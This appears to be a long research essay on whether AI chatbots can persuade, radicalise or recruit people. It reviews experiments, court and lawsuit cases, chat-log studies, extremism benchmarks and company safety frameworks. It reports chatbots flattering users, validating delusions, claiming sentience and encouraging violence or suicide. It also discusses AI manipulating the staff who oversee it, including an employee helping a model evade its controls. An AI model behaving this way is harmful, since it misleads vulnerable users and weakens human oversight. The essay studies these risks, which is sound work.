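In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people they had tested. In the policy experiments, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again between five and ten months after the conversation. The effect of talking to an AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of talking to a human had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants made a new decision about donating after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on it.

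Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a theory by about 20%, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. The follow-up period was much shorter than Hackenburg's, so the two results could be consistent. People may also keep a belief more easily when most news sources support it than when they keep contradicting it. If so, a belief that an AI had persuaded someone to adopt against the evidence would fade faster, unless that person had joined a group that kept repeating it.

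Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking to an AI about conspiracy theories surrounding one event also affects beliefs about later events. Days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, a conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about it by about 7 points, compared with an unrelated chat. After a second attempt two months later, those who had discussed the first one with the AI had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about the second. The researchers repeated the experiment after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversation again reduced belief by about 7 points, but it had no detectable effect on belief in conspiracy theories about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks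 later.

The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, and the conversations didn't change it. Hardly any participants supported violence beforehand, so support had almost no room to fall.

### Personalisation, flattery and repeated contact

A recruiter learns what each person cares about and adjusts his approach. It is unclear whether AI becomes more persuasive when it does the same. As Akbulut and colleagues note, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while earlier experiments led by Hackenburg found only small effects. The studies defined and carried out personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

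AI can tailor its arguments to individuals outside a laboratory. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The system guessed users' sex, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, that the AI could not have had. These claims were deceptive, but nothing in the published comments identifies which ones the system had tailored, so they can't be used to tell whether tailoring worked.

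Going along with people may affect their opinions less than one might expect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British adults took part in an experiment on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most of them discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Opinions shifted in favour of feminism even when the researchers had given the model no position to defend, so a chatbot can influence people without anyone intending it to. The model was also sycophantic in nearly every conversation, meaning that it reinforced the user's opinion and avoided really challenging it, by agreeing or by softening its disagreement. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and change of opinion, although sycophancy did affect how people experienced the chat.

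When almost every conversation is sycophantic, there are few others to compare them with, so researchers could easily miss a modest effect. A single session also can't show whether sycophancy makes people come back. The Unification Church's hosts flattered their guests partly to get them to return, and a researcher who observed only one ten-minute chat would have missed that too.

The biggest open question is how much repeated contact matters. Many of Hackenburg's participants had several conversations, but none of these experiments had one AI work on one person's beliefs for weeks. Suppose the first chat moves someone by 10 points. If each later chat adds half as much as the one before, ten chats will move them by about 20 points. If each adds as much as the first, ten chats could take them from one end of the scale to the other. It isn't clear from the existing results which is closer to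 the truth. The fading that Hackenburg observed makes frequent contact more important, because the effect has little time to wear off if someone talks to a chatbot every evening.

### Simulated radicalisation

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured radicalisation directly, but in characters played by a language model rather than in people. One copy of a small model played 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American social survey. Another copy talked to each character for 30 turns and tried to make one of the character's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war.

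The characters' answers became more extreme, and more so when the second copy reinforced a belief the character already considered important. This resembles the German radio results, in which Nazi broadcasts worked best where antisemitism was already strong. The change in the characters' answers also spread to related beliefs.

But it isn't independent evidence for that pattern in people. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many stories about people becoming extreme, and it may simply continue the conversation the way such stories usually go. This is especially likely because willingness to go to war rose even for beliefs from the list of unimportant ones, which included the view that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Very few people would behave like that. Seckin and colleagues do show that one AI system can push another towards extreme answers, which matters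 if people let such systems act for them.

### From a changed opinion to joining

Human participants in the experiments had to do and give up very little. They had volunteered, the researchers paid most of them, and a typical chat covered a single issue in 5 to 15 minutes. No one lost a friend by moving a slider from 50 to 64. The most money they could give up was a bonus of a few pounds or dollars, whereas Hirose gave up a job at NEC.

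A higher belief rating is closest to interest, the second of the five stages on the path from contact to action. Some people with a strong interest in a movement never join it. An experiment that measured only belief would have found no difference between the guests who joined the Unification Church after Galanter's workshops and those who dropped out late. None of the AI experiments gave participants a group to belong to or new friends to please. Akbulut and colleagues did increase their requests slightly, by asking people who were willing to sign a petition to write a statement of support as well. But they made these requests in a single session, whereas a movement can raise its demands over months.

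Some of these differences make AI look more dangerous than it is, and others make it look less so. Paid volunteers read long replies that they might ignore at home, and they had no friends with them who might have laughed at the argument. But the experiments left out people who talk to a chatbot for months, who are lonely or ill, or who are already half convinced. Researchers couldn't ethically test whether an AI can talk such people into joining a violent group, so evidence about them has to come from real cases.

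## What recorded cases of chatbot use show

Reports about "AI radicalisation" often mix up three kinds of case. Someone who has already decided to commit violence may ask a chatbot for practical help. Someone with a grievance or a suspicion may describe it to a chatbot that keeps agreeing. Or a chatbot may give someone a new and dangerous belief. Practical help isn't persuasion, and agreement can only strengthen an existing belief, so the number of attacks "linked to AI" is a poor guide to whether chatbots can recruit people.

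### Practical help

Deutscher Präventionstag (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors how extremists use technology, has listed more than 30 public cases in which attackers used AI as an operational assistant. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that a British public inquiry examined a similar list, and puts the deaths at more than 70. The cases include a car bombing in Las Vegas and a stabbing by a 16-year-old in Finland.

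People who ask for this kind of help have usually made up their minds already. It's also unclear how many of the 70 would have lived if the attackers hadn't had a chatbot, since people planned such attacks long before chatbots existed.

The list is probably incomplete. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that in nearly all of a cluster of recent incidents, the usual monitoring could not have detected the AI involvement. Even when a company notices something, the public may learn little about persuasion. According to TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*, OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 over activity related to violence, eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company didn't tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The ban suggests that she was already interested in violence,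 but it doesn't show whether any conversation had encouraged her.

Someone could also build a chatbot specifically to recruit, which GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, describes as a risk. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* found no evidence that any organisation was using chatbots to radicalise people. But LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a man who calls himself a National Socialist gave a model without safeguards a persona and sold access to it. Nobody has yet identified a person recruited by such a chatbot.

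### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

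The New Republic recounts that Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he created on the app Replika. He regarded it as his girlfriend and thought they would be together in heaven. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

Chail opened his Replika account about three weeks before he went to Windsor and exchanged more than 200 messages a day with the chatbot, Sarai. But earlier that year he had applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic, but found that he had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before the psychosis began. The plan came before both the chatbot and the psychosis. Sarai may have helped him go through with it, and a horrified friend might have stopped him, but the court record can't show what he would have done without the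 chatbot.

RSIS also concludes that the chatbot reinforced Chail's beliefs but wasn't their main source. It says the same of two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024, after they had talked to chatbots at length and pledged allegiance to the Islamic State. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, thinks chatbots are most likely to speed up radicalisation by accident, because people attribute empathy and motives to programs. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that users confided in.

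### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, worked at his father's debt-relief business and killed himself in autumn 2025. His family are suing Google, and The New Republic summarises their allegations. He began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August for travel plans and help with writing, then switched to its voice mode. According to the lawsuit, Gemini called him "my king", claimed to be sentient and in love with him, and told him that federal agents were watching him to hide the truth about conscious AI. On 29 September it allegedly sent him to Miami airport to destroy a truck carrying a robot and leave no witnesses. He went, but no truck came. The family say the chatbot then encouraged him to die.

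Google replied the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. It said it devotes significant resources to keeping users grounded in reality, but that its models are "not perfect".

If the family are right, the chatbot started Gavalas's belief within about two months. But these are one side's claims, and the plaintiffs chose which messages to quote. Google's reply raises the question of who began the story. If Gavalas proposed a spy fiction and later forgot that it was fiction, he supplied part of the belief himself. The full logs, in order, would help settle this.

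Even by his family's account, Gavalas didn't join any group or movement, and nobody else is known to have shared his particular beliefs. The New Republic argues that the difference between radicalisation and a mental health crisis matters less than what either may lead to. That is reasonable for a company deciding when to end a conversation, but much less so for anyone asking whether chatbots could draw healthy people into a movement, because the answer may be different for people who are losing touch with reality.

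### How agreement can feed on itself

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, comes partly from training. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the replies, people tend to rate agreement highly, and so the models learn to agree. Over a long conversation this can produce a loop:

1. The user mentions a half-formed suspicion.
2. The chatbot offers something that supports it.
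3. The user becomes more confident, and so is more likely to raise the suspicion again.
4. The chatbot supports it again.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this loop could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. The model's imaginary user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of the claims, and the more she believes a claim, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever piece best supports what she has just said.

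Suppose the sycophantic chatbot never lies. When the user voices the falsehood, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both pieces of evidence support the truth. The other 64% of the time, the chatbot can give her a true fact that supports the falsehood, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each such fact multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If she starts undecided, she would be more than 99% sure of the falsehood after seeing twelve more facts for it than against it.

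Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became 99% confident in a falsehood. Forcing the chatbot to be truthful or warning users that it might be sycophantic reduced the number misled, but neither removed the risk. Warned users did worse with a truthful sycophantic chatbot than with one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

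The simulated user makes no mistakes in reasoning, so the model is a good argument against assuming that intelligence would protect people. But she has no friends to ask, never looks anything up, and begins half convinced. In this model, someone who thinks there is one chance in a million that the universe is fake would almost never voice the idea, so the chatbot would nearly always support their belief that it is real. The model therefore explains how agreement can strengthen a suspicion, but not where an outlandish one comes from.

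*What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) describes a scientific review that calls a similar process the "amplification spiral". The reviewers hypothesize that chatbots drive this process by mirroring how a person writes, continually adapting to that person, and affirming what he tells them. Kremidas-Courtney compares chatbots to intelligence officers, who use the same techniques to recruit spies.

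Unlike an intelligence officer or a recruiter for a movement, who steers people toward a chosen goal, a sycophantic chatbot goes along with whatever they say. Sycophancy alone should therefore produce many private doctrines rather than one movement. To recruit, a chatbot would also need a goal, which a developer, an extremist or the model's own training might give it.

### What the chat logs contain

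*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had an AI model label them and checked a sample by hand.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% described the user or his ideas as greatly significant. Users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

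About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that he had to kill its employees. When he wrote about this, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring his AI girlfriend back and then take revenge. He killed himself. His case is the closest in the logs to ideological violence. Across all the logs, users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Chatbots discouraged violence in about 17% of these cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated it, 17% and 33%.

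Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. Delusional messages from each side helped to predict delusional messages from the other, beyond what the recipient's own earlier messages predicted. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted slightly longer. The largest influence was the chatbot's effect on itself, as its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. This makes sense because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, which includes any earlier claim it made to be conscious.

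Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction doesn't prove causation. The AI that labelled each message also read the three messages before it, so a delusional message from the chatbot could have made the user's innocent reply look delusional. For about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional, most human raters disagreed. The logs are consistent with mutual influence, but they can't show how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

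Where researchers could identify the model, most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Human raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and reinforced delusions. They often described its successor, GPT-5, as calming users down, although one rater saw it redirect a user and feed the delusion in the same sentence. Newer chatbots may be safer, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that they still behaved in some of the same ways when given the opening parts of real conversations from 18 people who had been through such spirals.

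### Users who were skilled and previously well

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, according to Chandra and colleagues, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots were flattering them but carried on anyway. Brooks stopped believing after he described his theory to another company's chatbot, which told him the theory was almost certainly wrong.

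These cases show that a person with a skilled job and no psychiatric record can get caught up in such a spiral. A clean record doesn't rule out vulnerability, though, because every first episode of psychosis happens to someone who hasn't had one before. Torres was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality. Brooks reportedly spent some 300 hours on his conversations in three weeks, which leaves little time for sleep, and lack of sleep can also bring on delusions.

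Most of the publicised cases that *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes in detail involve people who were already vulnerable. One had bipolar disorder, and another had schizophrenia. A 41-year-old man who developed grandiose and persecutory beliefs after long hours of using AI at work had been psychotic before, was taking hormones and was hardly sleeping. For at least one person, the researchers found no report of earlier vulnerability. Journalists may well prefer cases like this, because it is more surprising when someone with no known psychiatric history loses touch with reality.

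*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from the user's relatives, friends or acquaintances. Delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot may have played no part, or the person writing may not have known what it had said. The most common delusional theme, found in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. This belief is the closest thing to a shared doctrine in any of these collections, and chatbots often supply it by claiming to have feelings.

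None of these studies shows whether educated people are at greater or lesser risk. Only four of Moore's 19 participants gave any demographic details.

### How often it happens

The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the logs, has documented almost 300 cases. We cannot judge whether that is a lot without knowing how many people became ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

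A 2019 meta-analysis led by the epidemiologist Hannah Jongsma found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. At that rate, more than 200,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots were harmless, and many would presumably tell ChatGPT about their delusions. All 300 cases could therefore be coincidence. But if chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause about 2,000 extra cases a year, too few to notice in the total.

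Companies have better data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That figure includes people who were ill before they used a chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to lead a user to form false beliefs about reality. In some of these, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, but they found some users who had adopted, and then acted on, conspiracy theories that Claude had validated.

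A rate per conversation can't be turned into a rate per person. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous. The 100 dangerous conversations could belong to 100 different people or all to one person. The second possibility looks more like the spirals in the logs. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't follow anyone through months of use.

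The study also found that users gave more positive ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trains its models on such ratings may be rewarding the behaviour it wants to prevent. These conversations made up a larger share of rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed.

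### What extremism benchmarks measure

Several organisations now test how chatbots respond to extremists. In its first benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. It judged 32% of the answers usable, rising to 42% when the request claimed to be for research, according to DW. Each test was a single message. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* notes that Claude came out safest of the major chatbots, but that the comparison was uneven because Claude was a more advanced paid version.

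The second edition tested 162 models with 627 questions and ranked 134 of them. Only two passed, both made by Anthropic. The worst were modified copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Two original models refused to explain how to radicalise someone gradually, but copies without the safeguards gave numbered steps. Those steps are help for a human recruiter and don't show that the model could recruit anyone itself.

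Testers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses. Most of the help was practical, but Character.AI also encouraged violence, according to TAG24. Encouragement is closer to persuasion than practical help is, but the testers were pretending, so the study couldn't measure whether it would have persuaded anyone.

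Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, told GZERO Media that much of the real harm happens in longer conversations. A new benchmark therefore tests models over several turns. Ash doesn't expect the benchmark to solve the problem of models without safeguards, which he thinks are probably the biggest current risk.

Testing models over several turns is a clear improvement, because a model that refuses one blunt question may comply after an hour of friendly conversation. But a benchmark still measures what a model writes, not what a person then believes or does, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that a model has recruited anyone. A model that refuses every request for help with an attack could also still be unsafe for someone like Chail, who didn't need instructions from Sarai, because it could repeatedly tell a lonely user that he was right.

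## How to assess the risk of manipulation by advanced AI

No experiment has tested whether an AI can take someone from first contact to violence, and no recorded case clearly shows an AI doing so. Researchers can still assess the risk by asking what human recruiters provided at each stage and whether an AI could provide it too.

### What an AI could supply at each stage

| Stage | What human recruiters supplied | Could an AI supply it? | Does a current test measure it? |
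|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Approaches in the street, through friends or at free classes | Yes, very cheaply, and many people start the conversation themselves | No, because researchers recruit and pay the participants |
| Interest | Warmth, patience and answers to each person's objections | Mostly | Partly, through changes in belief after one short chat |
| Joining | Friends in the group, a room full of people who agree, introductions to others | Companionship in part, agreement by means of false accounts, introductions if there is anyone to meet | No |
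| Commitment | Growing requests, shared homes and jobs, distance from old friends | Requests, but not a home or a job | Barely, through petitions and small donations |
| Action | A trusted leader, comrades to let down, weapons and training | Approval and some practical help | Benchmarks test whether a model helps, not whether a person acts |

The case that an AI could do a recruiter's job is strongest at the second stage. A chatbot could answer objections as patiently as the missionary who won over Lester, the linguistics student, and could do so for a million people at once, at any hour. Some benchmarks check for tactics that keep users talking. DarkBench, one that Akbulut and colleagues describe, uses single messages, so it can't measure whether users return.

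Consensus would be easy to fake online. Someone could fill a discussion group with AI accounts that all agree, which would put the one human member in much the same position as the students in Asch's conformity experiments. The pressure to conform might be weaker than it is face to face.

An AI service may pose a greater risk by introducing users to one another than by persuading them itself. If it put users with the same suspicion in touch, they would have the beginnings of a group and could give one another the friendship and real-world help that the software can't. A company can ban these introductions much more easily than it can ban subtle persuasion.

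An AI could carry out only some stages of recruitment. It could handle the early conversations and pass the most promising people to a human. Or it could coach a human recruiter and never speak to the recruit. An experiment on conversations between people and chatbots would miss this second kind of influence.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple multiplication shows which of these stages matter most:

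number who act = people contacted × share who engage × share who join × share who act

The figures below are assumptions, not forecasts:

- Human recruiters contact 10,000 people. One in ten engages, and one in twenty of those joins. This is roughly what Barker found for the Unification Church, but her figures begin with people who had already visited a centre, so they flatter the recruiters.
- One member in 100 takes part in violence, which is at the low end of the estimate for Aum.
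- An AI contacts 10 million people. It is ten times worse than the humans at getting people to engage, and ten times worse at getting them to join.

| Scenario | Contacted | Engage | Join | Act | Expected number who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Human recruiters with a better argument | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| AI | 10 million | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5 |
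| AI, but members rarely act | 10 million | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

An AI could be dangerous even if it is a poor recruiter, because the number of people it recruits is the number it contacts multiplied by the share it persuades. For example, an AI that is a hundred times less effective per person than a human recruiter, but contacts a thousand times as many people, would recruit ten times as many.

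A change of one percentage point matters more in the late stages because the shares there are so small. If the human recruiters got 11% of people to engage instead of 10%, the total would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, but if 2% of members acted instead of 1%, it would double. The last row of the table shows that the AI's whole advantage would disappear if people who joined through a chatbot had no comrades and were a tenth as likely to act.

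Nobody knows the true shares for an AI. If each of the three shares could be three times too high or too low, the AI total of 5 could be anything from about 0.2 to 135. The multiplication also assumes that the stages are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who answers a message from a stranger may be lonelier than someone who comes along with a friend, and may be more or less likely to act. Some of these people would also have become violent without the AI, and an estimate of the harm the AI caused should leave them out.

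The estimate is most useful for showing what to measure. Existing experiments mostly measure the strength of the argument, but the total depends just as much on how many people an AI reaches and what they do after they join.

### The case for serious concern

Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that human persuasion is limited mainly by a shortage of personal attention. Political canvassing has small effects, but a canvasser gets only a few minutes with each voter. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, but no one can recruit them on a large scale. An AI that people talk to every day could remove that limit even if it argued no better than a person.

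Barnes describes three kinds of system that would worry her:

- A highly persuasive AI. People know it may be lying and may show them fake videos, yet after talking to it about half of them trust it more than any other source.
- A companion. After some months, about half of its users have an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
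- An assistant. It is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of its users also trust it on things they can't check, and let it filter their news.

She thought persuasion would be fairly easy to train, because a developer can ask people what they think after each conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice chats. She gave a 15% chance that the highly persuasive system would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term plans, and 30% each for the companion and the assistant. She called these "very made-up numbers" and thought the whole problem was perhaps a tenth as serious as AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own.

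One of Barnes's reasons for doubt has since weakened. She noted that short conversations hardly seemed to change political opinions, but AI models have now shifted people's opinions by about 13 points in 15 minutes. Most of that effect faded within months, though Barnes had already explained that fading might not matter much, because a persuader doesn't have to convince people permanently if they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

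A movement could also use AI to keep its existing members. Of every 100 people who joined the Unification Church after a London workshop, about 60 left within two years. If an AI companion that was always ready to discuss their doubts had halved the number who left, the church would have kept 70 members instead of 40 without recruiting anyone else. Barnes worries more broadly that AI could help ideologies keep their followers and pass on doctrine more exactly, and that the ideologies most determined to spread would gain most.

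The best reply is that people often leave a movement because of how they have to live. A member exhausted from selling flowers all day may leave even if a chatbot is endlessly patient with them. The companion and the assistant also depend on the user's trust, which could break the first time the user catches one of them promoting a particular view.

### The case for doubt

Conversion rates are low even when recruiters have every advantage, as at the Unification Church's workshops. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017, despite enormous spending on persuasion. Like Mercier, she thinks evolution should have made people hard to manipulate. She also notes that the CIA's MKUltra programme, which sought ways to control minds with drugs and other methods, had little success.

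The estimate shows, though, that a low rate is not very reassuring when contact costs almost nothing. A stronger objection is that the joining stage seems to depend on real people, since Galanter's joiners differed from his late dropouts in their personal ties, not their beliefs. If belief was never what held people back, a machine that is extremely good at changing beliefs would do little to make them join.

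That seems right about movements that recruit through friends, but it applies less well to Hirose or the vet who read Asahara's book, who were drawn in by text before they knew anyone in the movement. It also assumes a chatbot can't become a social tie itself, yet Chail's relationship with his Replika companion evidently felt real to him.

The risk also depends on whether people consult rival persuaders. A recruit in the 1970s couldn't easily check what her hosts told her, but someone today can paste a doctrine into a different company's chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. Allan Brooks lost faith in his mathematical discovery in roughly this way. This defence works only if people want a second opinion. Barnes expects users of her imagined assistant to become locked in to one product, and the motivated reasoner who stops looking once he has an answer he likes would not open another.

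People may also come to distrust AI as they learn what it can do. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI changed their beliefs more easily, so growing distrust should lower the share who engage. But a person who stops believing any AI will also ignore an AI's warning that his new friends are dangerous, and several of the movements in this history began by teaching recruits to distrust everybody else.

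Barnes also points out that people, including respondents to the surveys behind much of this debate, sometimes profess a belief to show which side they are on. Such beliefs are easier to change but have less effect on what people do. She adds that past alarms about technology ruining people's judgement have mostly been wrong, so new ones should face a higher burden of proof.

Skeptics have the better case on mass recruitment at present, because nobody has shown that an AI can get people through the later stages of recruitment. Their case is weaker on long companionship with an AI, because there is no evidence either way.

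### A few people with rare access

All of this concerns how many people an AI might recruit, but for some purposes it would need only one. Aum needed very few people who could make sarin. Average effects are almost useless for predicting whether an AI could persuade a particular chemist, a guard at a weapons store or an engineer who can copy a company's most advanced model.

Suppose 200 people have some dangerous kind of access, and an AI has a 1% chance of talking each of them into misusing it. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the chance per person is 0.1%, the chance that at least one gives in is still about 18%. A study of 1,000 participants could easily miss a 0.1% effect.

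The staff who oversee AI systems are hard to shield from manipulation because talking to the models is part of their job. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient. He went public, said he had found it a lawyer, and lost his job. There is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to achieve anything, and Lemoine said his religious beliefs had influenced his conclusion. But he was a skilled professional assigned to examine the system, and talking to it changed his view of what he owed it.

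The belief that an AI is conscious is also the most common theme in the accounts of chatbot delusions. For most users it affects only their own lives, but an employee who held it might feel obliged to help a model evade its controls. People can also take the idea seriously and come to care about the welfare of AI systems through good arguments, without being manipulated, so it makes sense to monitor how employees use their access rather than what they think about machine consciousness.

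OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sealed-off training environments, automatic monitoring, and safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage. A sealed environment can keep a model off the internet, but employees who read the model's output can still be influenced by it. So can the people who run the reviews, who may also use AI to help them.

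The easiest protection is probably to require two people for any dangerous step. If each has a 1% chance of giving in, and they decide separately, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. The protection is much weaker if they share an office and both spend all day with the same model. The experiments on nurses suggest that letting people consult a colleague also helps.

### How companies and the EU treat the risk

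AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous and describe what they will do if a model acquires them. The companies disagree about whether to include manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, the same level as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, arguing that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

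The definition sensibly covers behaviour as well as belief, and a whole course of interactions. But Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. That fits a movement that recruits with a bot, but not obviously a chatbot that flatters a lonely user into a delusion when nobody intended it to. The framework also sets lower, early-warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

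OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction by dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

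A critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable, saying that persuasion was hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as help with chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even on the new list of research categories, where OpenAI puts possible severe risks that it is still working out how to test. This is the strongest criticism, because if persuasion is hard to test, that is a reason to put it on that list.

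Manipulation is now covered again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. It sets three tiers of danger for each of the other three but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It focuses mainly on influence operations and elections. The harms it counts as severe include a single incident with more than 50 deaths. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people, so it would not have met that threshold.

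Monitoring has the big advantage of covering real users over months, but it can only find manipulation on the company's own service, and only after it has begun. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because a model had accessed outside systems, not because of persuasion.

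Anthropic also divides the subject between two documents. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic does assess harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy regulators. Both companies therefore cover manipulation in the document the law requires, but don't include it among the main risks in their voluntary one.

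Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI practices that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where the practice causes significant harm or is likely to.

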